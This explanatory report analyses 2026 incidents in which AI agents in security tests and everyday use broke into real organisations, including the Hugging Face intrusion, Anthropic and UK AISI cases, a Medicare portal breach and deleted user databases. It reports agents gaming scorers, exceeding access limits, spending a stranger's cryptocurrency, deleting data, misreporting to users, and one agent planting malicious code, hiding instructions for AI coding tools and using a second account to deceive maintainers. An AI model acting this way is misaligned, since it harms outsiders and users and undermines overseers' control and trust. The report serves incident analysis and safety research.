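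Later that day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that it already had, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its evidence. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

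OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for eleven days before anyone began to stop them. The alert that exposed them came from their attack on OpenAI and had no direct connection to Hugging Face. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone, their discovery would have depended on Hugging Face following up the address it had found, which it presumably would have done eventually.

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it tested the monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, staff received an alert, understood much of what it meant and let the run continue.

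### Were the agents looking for answers or for the scoring rules?

Willison wrote in his first account, on 22 July, that the model had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to its test. OpenAI later gave a similar explanation, calling the search for solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident and classing it as reward hacking. METR concludes that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

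Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. By the time of the break-in, many of them could therefore produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read in the paper describing the test that a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw. They expected the scorer to check this and looked for a way to get past the check. They hoped Hugging Face would hold records from other runs showing how the scoring worked, and some thought part of the scorer might run there.

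The version of the test OpenAI used made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

METR had an AI system examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. The system labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a record of a successful attempt could reveal both the solution and how the scorer had treated it.

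The two accounts also agree more than their summaries suggest. OpenAI reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The agents' motive may also have changed over time. The agent that broke into the application on Modal was hoping to find a solution to its task, while METR's sample comes from a single hour two days later. Some agents had no clear plan. In METR's sample, 44 showed signs of exploring whatever access they could get, and 25 were following another agent's assignment or taking a share of the work.

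The agents already had the equivalent of an answer key, but they kept going because they had never seen the scorer and could not tell what it would accept. If OpenAI had told them that the flag alone was enough, most would probably have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could then have cheated on every task without leaving the sandbox. Other causes, including the fifth of the tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, made them more likely to look for a way to cheat in the first place.

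### What METR was able to examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the material dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the first message boards, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and the quality of the company's response. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

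OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings, but says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

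METR at first had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided more between visits. METR estimates that the final set of roughly 1,300 transcripts contains a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board in the week of the attack.

Many of these transcripts run to millions of tokens, so the investigators could read only small parts themselves. They gave most of the work to agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR saw no sign that the agents doing the analysis lied, but could not rule it out.

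Some of the findings are firmer than others. The counts of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages and files come largely from searches for fixed text patterns, which anyone with the data could repeat. The count of 700 attackers and the breakdown of motives depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts. OpenAI's account is the only public source on the decisions in June and July that let the tests continue.

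## What have other agents done on reaching real systems?

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its security tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three break-ins. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its tests were attacking real people. OpenAI also searched its records, and by mid-October had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them months old.

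These cases were all much smaller than the Hugging Face intrusion. But they involved models from different companies, in tests that different organisations set up in different ways, so it is harder to attribute them all to one company's mistakes.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total.

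Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into a system and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring used with the commercially available versions.

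Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website address. When Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real one online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

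During its test, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling new employees of another fictional company to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the company would install it. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, and the email provider required a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, failed, and then found a provider that would give it an address.

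The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's defences removed it. One was a security company's scanner that checks new packages for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Mythos 5 had no information about the company when it published the package.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself that the environment was staged. It did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and it took the computers' date of 2026, which was correct, as proof of the staging. When scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

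The third model, an internal research model, couldn't reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without prompting.

The research model was the newest of the three and Opus 4.7 the oldest, so newer models may be getting better at this. The evidence is thin, though, because the three models faced different scenarios with different clues, two of the three incidents consist of a single run, and even the model that stopped had already broken in. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in August its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also named two alignment problems.

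### AISI's test with the internet deliberately open

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work much as a human attacker would, and nobody told them they were offline. It also turned off the developers' classifiers for cyber requests. OpenAI (2026), whose models took part, explains that the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

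UK AISI ran seven models on two challenges of this kind, for a total of 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The most serious sequence lasted about a day and a half. Willison reproduces its main steps from AISI's technical report:

1. Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found an open-source project that it mistook for part of it.
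2. It submitted a change to the project's code, described as a fix for a crash, that contained malicious code.
3. It used a second account to endorse the change, emailed both maintainers under invented names, and hid instructions for AI coding tools in a fault report.
4. A suspicious outsider ran the code in a sandbox, which the agent could briefly control, and then warned publicly that the change contained malware.
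5. The agent denied it. It planned a supporting comment from its second account for a few minutes later, so that the comment would look independent.

The maintainer refused the change. The agent also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public. It also put a server containing attack code on the internet, but the set-up did not work. Models from competing companies used resources left behind by each other's agents even though they shared only the public internet, unlike OpenAI's agents, which shared a package store.

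AISI has found no resulting harm to anyone, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. For example, the outsider who tested the code could have run it on an ordinary computer instead of in a sandbox.

Willison was surprised that AISI had placed no restrictions on the network, but not at all by what followed. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That was a reasonable question about Anthropic's 2025 reports, because only the company had the logs. There is less reason to suspect a stunt here, because a government institute that sells no models reported the attack, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

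Other developers had similar accidents. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, much as Opus 4.7 had done. The model had also found and used credentials for operating the site. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta disclosed a testing error that gave one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness at another company. Google has said that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

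### Four runs in 100,000 and eight in 100

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, and ten out of 122 is about 8 in 100. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but this doesn't show that AISI's agents were that much more dangerous.

Much of the difference is probably due to how often the models had an opportunity to reach real systems. All of AISI's runs had open internet access. Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained it, and most of the company's cyber evaluations are not connected to the internet. If, to use an invented number, only 600 of the 141,006 runs had both a live connection and a real target that looked like part of the exercise, the six break-ins would be 1 in 100 of those runs.

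Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into somebody's systems, while AISI counted any out-of-scope action, whether or not it succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's broken server is therefore in AISI's figures but would not have been in Anthropic's.

AISI used only two challenges, while Anthropic's total covers many different tests. Of AISI's 122 runs, 78 involved Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two very capable models. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going out of scope.

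Neither set of runs consists of independent trials. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario and company name, and some of AISI's agents used accounts that earlier agents had left for them. Anthropic's total may not be final. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September assessment covered four incidents instead of three.

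Comparing models within AISI's test is fairer, since they had much the same tasks. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did in 44 runs combined, but that is only about nine runs each.

AISI later built a test to measure this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. Another model simulated the results of every action, so nothing reached the real internet.

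| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The incident at AISI was therefore not a fluke, at least for Mythos 5. The low rates for the newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Opus 4.8 also usually reached its text limit before the test ended, so its rate could be too low.

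GPT-6 Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, after doing far better on OpenAI's own test of overreach. A developer who had seen only one of the two tests would have badly misjudged the model. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were made up, so it might act differently on the real internet. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that its attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

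### OpenAI's list of 19 cases

Anthropic and AISI had both asked their agents to attack something. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She argues that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incidents possible. This is a fair objection to much of the evidence from security tests, but it does not apply to some of the cases on OpenAI's list, where the agent was supposed to be looking up statistics.

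In September, OpenAI published the first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the list had 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October but mostly from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The 19 cases can't be turned into a rate, because they came partly from a search of what OpenAI called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and no outsider knows how many similar cases the search missed.

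**The Medicare portal.** OpenAI's review also found a breach in Australia, which is now one of the best recorded of these cases because documents about it were tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those documents. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

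The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The portal normally provided statistics to the public, but the agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, taken credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. The Australian government had also found no sign that the agent reached personal information, but it was still investigating when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September. Albanese said the agent might have reached other systems too, including some concerned with health and crime statistics (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*).

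On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete a test task. The testers had not given it any money. It found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet that somebody had left in public, and used that wallet to pay.

The model's written reasoning includes doubts about whether it had permission, followed by the argument that the details were public and the "funds could be stolen anytime", and the conclusion, "We can deploy!" A later passage returns to whether this was ethical and concludes that the money was "effectively abandoned", an argument that would justify taking any property its owner had left unsecured.

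A third agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that OpenAI has not named. When the site blocked its first request, the agent found a way around the controls. It too wrote several times about whether its actions were ethical, but carried on. The model grading the agent's research did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers as correct. In the most recent case on the list, one of these automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

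Fortune (2026) describes a less obvious case of agents using somebody else's property. For roughly two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, as a private message board. The wiki's owners presumably lost little, but OpenAI had no right to use it, just as the agent had no right to spend the money in the wallet.

### Accidents in ordinary use

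Testers had removed safeguards in most of the cases so far. Users have also reported damage from coding agents during everyday work, with no attacker or security test involved. The victims are usually the users themselves.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when it had instructions to change nothing. The agent then told him, incorrectly, that the data could not be recovered.

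A year later, three developers complained separately that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted local files or live data while working on their systems. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in one case the damage began after the model had finished the requested task. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), an AI incident database entry, describes the loss of entire operational databases. The entry relies on press coverage, so it is not independent confirmation. No one has identified one fault that explains all three reports.

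The complaints are plausible, because OpenAI had warned of something similar before the release. OpenAI reported that, in simulations of internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI said the model could also delete a user's whole home folder by mistake.

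Three complaints don't show how often this happens, since nobody has published the number of tasks that went well, but they do reveal a gap in the safeguards. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks is unlikely to stop a command to delete a folder, because programmers often delete folders. Whether the command is harmful depends on which folder it deletes and what the user wanted.

Agents also exceed their instructions without destroying anything. OpenAI told one internal model to report the results of an experiment only in Slack, the company's messaging system. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model instead followed the public instructions of the benchmark it was working on and submitted the results on GitHub. To do this, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access that should have stopped it. The results it published were a real improvement to a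 training method.

### How long it took to find out

A developer who loses a database usually notices at once, but outsiders whose systems were entered by agents during tests often did not find out until the organisation running the test told them, sometimes months later.

| Case | When it happened | When the organisation running the agent found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
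| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | By about 4 August |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

AISI was by far the quickest. Its general network monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But agents had already been acting outside their task for up to three days. The detection depended on the agent's traffic looking odd, and AISI did not monitor the agents' actions in real time.

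Anthropic took up to three months to learn of its incidents, although the evidence was in its transcripts. Once it looked, it found them in about a day. OpenAI was also slow to learn of its cases. Of the four it disclosed in October, all from June, it did not know about three, including the cryptocurrency payment, until August or September. Ciaran Martin, who founded and ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but a common failure, which was testing without monitoring.

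The victims' own defences did not make up for this. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations affected in its case, and neither had detected the break-in. Hugging Face, however, noticed its intruders before OpenAI did.

The Medicare case also shows that a warning can come weeks after the discovery. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to tell the agency responsible. A spokesperson told Forlini that the company had not notified the government earlier because it did not know about the breach, which does not explain the delay after 12 August.

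OpenAI eventually sent its warning to an email address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. The agency was partly responsible for the last part of the delay, but it could not start repairing the flaw until OpenAI reported it. For nearly three months, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, perhaps to do more than read file names.

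According to Fortune, US Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face intrusion, he and his colleague Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December.

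## Why do models take harmful actions that nobody asked for?

People explain these incidents in two main ways. One is misalignment, meaning that the models broke rules a better-trained model would have kept. The other is misconfiguration, meaning that people set up the tests badly and the models did more or less what the tests called for. The difference matters because testers can fix a bad test, but a tendency that comes from training stays with the model wherever it is used, including on customers' computers.

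Most published accounts combine the two. They cite training that rewarded cheating, tasks with no permitted solution, very long runs, messages from other agents, the model's false belief that its environment was simulated, and instructions that didn't state the limits.

### Training that rewarded cheating

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the high-scoring attempts. If the model cheats in one of those attempts and the grader doesn't detect it, training reinforces the cheating along with the rest of the attempt.

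OpenAI found examples of this when it reviewed the training of the models that attacked Hugging Face. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library that it could not see, by sending test inputs to the original and comparing the outputs. The agent found a weakness that gave it access to the original, which it then copied. In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular time in its "updated" field, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its machine, gave itself administrator rights and changed the record. Both agents received a positive reward.

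The review also found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which is much less serious than breaking into a company. But in one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed and exploited infrastructure outside their task.

That rise would be expected if rewards were reinforcing the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they were. OpenAI had no comparison run in which cheating went unrewarded, and its graph covers only part of the training. The model was also becoming more capable, so it may have become better at finding weaknesses that it would have used earlier if it could.

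*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) gives more direct evidence of what a model is aiming for. The study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Greater skill alone would not obviously produce that shift, since the test was about whom to please. Still, o3 is an old model, and siding with a grader in an artificial conflict is much less serious than a break-in.

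InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

No OpenAI model has produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. That would be at least 270 tasks, which is more than the 198 without a correct answer. The estimate may be too high, or models may have got correct answers to some impossible tasks by a forbidden route, which OpenAI's version of the test did not check for.

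Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks, and the rest were among the 700 solved ones. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one.

This is a very strong association, but agents with an unsolved task did not always end up on the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were only 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents of any kind communicated on the main board, so at least 70% of those with unsolved tasks never did. Some of them may have run out of time before they found the board.

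Impossible tasks can also do harm during training. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and a failure earns nothing. If honest work has a 60% chance of success, it earns 0.6 points on average, while a cheat that the grader misses half the time earns only 0.5. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so even a cheat that the grader misses one time in twenty earns more on average. If the grader also takes away a point for every cheat it catches, cheating on an impossible task is worthwhile only if the grader misses it more than half the time. Broken tasks combined with a lenient grader therefore teach cheating efficiently, even if nobody intends it. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that at its scale it is difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

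So impossible tasks and rewarded cheating can both be part of the explanation. A model that learned in training to look for a way around a broken task would probably do the same in a test.

### Long runs

OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and that agents were more likely to join the message board the more reasoning they were allowed to do. Some agents had far larger budgets than customers can buy. The agent that founded the main board discovered that it could write to the package store, then worked for another seven hours before asking other agents for help. With a smaller budget, it might have stopped before posting anything.

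A longer run can increase the danger even if the model's behaviour at each step stays the same. Suppose, to use an invented number, that an agent stuck on a task has a 1% chance in each hour of trying something out of scope. The chance that it does so at least once is about 5% over five hours and about 50% over 70 hours. Long failure may also change the agent's behaviour and raise the hourly chance, but OpenAI's figures aren't enough to tell whether this happens. A time limit helps in both cases. If failure does change behaviour, a developer could also make the agent stop and report when it has made no progress.

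Users' complaints suggest that agents are overeager more often than they cheat on tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, taken from public posts. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories and labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. It rated 121 reports (3.4%) as severe. Nobody has verified the reports. Users are also more likely to notice a deleted folder than a successful cheat, so the true share of reward hacking could be higher.

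### Messages from other agents

An agent may also misbehave because it has seen others do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents worked in teams that shared a record of submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

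Rejecting the cheat had a limited effect, as 34% of the agents that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

These experiments are better evidence of cause than the incidents are, because Vaid could change what the agents saw and keep the rest the same. They involved cheating on tests, though, and an agent that copies a teammate's cheat might still refuse to attack a company.

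OpenAI's training may have made its agents especially receptive to one another. The company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this cooperation carried over to improvised channels. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

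Teamwork may explain why some agents described by METR risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the others. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath". The pursuit of reward explains this poorly, because an agent trained only to maximise its own score should not volunteer. However, some volunteers had already concluded that they had little chance of succeeding themselves, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, an AI system identified helping peers or the group as a motive in 21.

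### The belief that the target was part of the exercise

Anthropic's main explanation is that its models believed they were in a simulation. The prompt had described one, and security exercises commonly include realistic details, so a convincing company website was not clear evidence that the company was real. If the belief had been true, the attacks would have harmed nobody. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, as one would expect if the false belief had been driving its actions.

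Claude Opus 4.7 did not stop, although it recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real. Anthropic concludes overall that the model carried on because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but the company's description of the runs reports that reasoning in only two of the four. Even in those two, the model no longer thought it was acting on a fake system, where its actions would have been harmless. It thought instead that a real company had somehow become a legitimate target.

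The case of Mythos 5, which concluded that the real internet was staged, is harder to judge. The model may simply have been mistaken, or training may have made it good at finding reasons to continue, including this one. Its written reasoning would look much the same either way. UK AISI has the same difficulty with its own incident, and says that its analysis of whether the agent thought it was in a fictional test gives "a mixed picture".

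A false belief explains much less of what agents did at OpenAI. Agents there wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. The agent that spent a stranger's cryptocurrency discussed whether it had permission to use real money.

### Limits that nobody stated

UK AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people or to leave outsiders alone on the open internet. It says it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed such instructions. Anthropic thinks its own incidents would probably not have happened if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

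Models seem unsure where the limits are. In a separate study of cheating in security tests, AISI asked models afterwards about what they had done. The models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of them may have genuinely misunderstood what was allowed. Their answers could also come from having learned to present their work favourably.

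Agents sometimes try to get around limits that are stated explicitly. ExploitGym's instructions restricted agents to the intended flaw, but METR found that the agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. The wording may have contributed, because it described what would count as a pass, and an agent trying to pass will treat such a rule as an obstacle. Telling the agents whose systems were off limits, and why, might have worked better, but nobody has tested that on these agents.

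In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models with its production harness and more complete instructions. OpenAI's report attributes this effect to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another.

This is good evidence against the idea that the models were determined to break out whatever anyone told them. It doesn't show that they are safe in production, for several reasons:

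- OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so nobody outside the company can tell which one mattered.
- It published the relative fall but not the rates themselves. A hundredth of a high rate could still be too many.
- "Could fall" describes what was possible in the experiments, which may not be the typical result.
- The tendency is still in the model, and could return under other instructions or in a situation they did not foresee. Users complained that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted their files during everyday work, where there was no ExploitGym and no impossible test.

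A lower rate of harmful actions also does less to reduce harm when agents share their discoveries. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but only one had to find the first working credentials and post them for the others. A hundredfold cut would have left 7 agents, which would almost certainly have achieved less than 700 did, but not necessarily a hundred times less.

### Differences between models on the same tests

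The set-up can't be the whole explanation, because different models behave differently in the same test. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published rates of cheating for 20 models on what it calls ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes interfering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

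The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others that InternetUA reports from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

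The order of the top two means little, because a rate near 1% may rest on only a few runs. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, so something about the models themselves must account for it. The developer alone doesn't explain it, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

OpenAI's position is notable because its earlier models did badly. The news site Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. The tests differ, so the fall to 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't directly measure progress, but OpenAI's training very likely helped. A low rate on one test also doesn't guarantee a low rate on another, as AISI's simulated security challenges showed for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model at the top of the table.

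AISI's study of cheating, which covered 475 runs of each of five models, found smaller differences between them. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Of the three OpenAI models, the newest had the middle rate. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's conclusion that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", and not only by how capable the model is.

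The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) describes a task in the same study that AISI had misconfigured, making it impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert. AISI published the study on 21 July, four days before its agents began acting against real people.

### Four readings of the incidents

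Anthropic has a good case for calling its three incidents mainly an operational failure. It told the models something false, asked them to attack a target, and gave them a connection that nobody knew about. The models used basic techniques, worked only on the assigned exercise, and showed no sign of pursuing goals of their own. But this explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company better than why it stayed there. A human security tester who realised that the servers belonged to an uninvolved company would have to stop, whatever the briefing had said. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism, saying that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal regardless of what the model believed.

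OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. An attack on that scale probably did need all three. Most agents never took part, and the group might have achieved little without sharing credentials and methods. But the individual conditions were not rare. OpenAI reports impossible tasks and improvised message boards in training from May onwards, and reward hacking in all current frontier models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes researchers who found 18,000 posts on a German site by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The site is apparently the wiki on OpenAI's list of incidents, and the agents were supposed to be retrieving information from the web. When tens of thousands of agents run for days, a combination that is rare for any one agent can become likely to occur somewhere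 in the group.

UK AISI claims more modestly that its set-up, including the faulty prompt in some runs, explains only part of what happened. In other runs, agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. These runs are the best evidence that agents can do this even when the task is possible. Difficulty could still be a cause, because an agent may treat a solvable task as impossible if it hasn't found the solution. UK AISI's claim is the easiest to defend, but partly because it leaves the rest of the explanation open.

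In a September essay quoted by Forlini, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argues that training probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for successful cheating. When the scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the model anyway, which makes the model more likely to cheat the next time. OpenAI's examples of the copied library and the altered post fit this explanation. It also accounts for agents that knew an action was out of scope and took it regardless, because rewarding results teaches a model to get them, whether or not it can state the rules. The agent that downloaded hospital-bed data fits too, since its grader accepted some of the answers.

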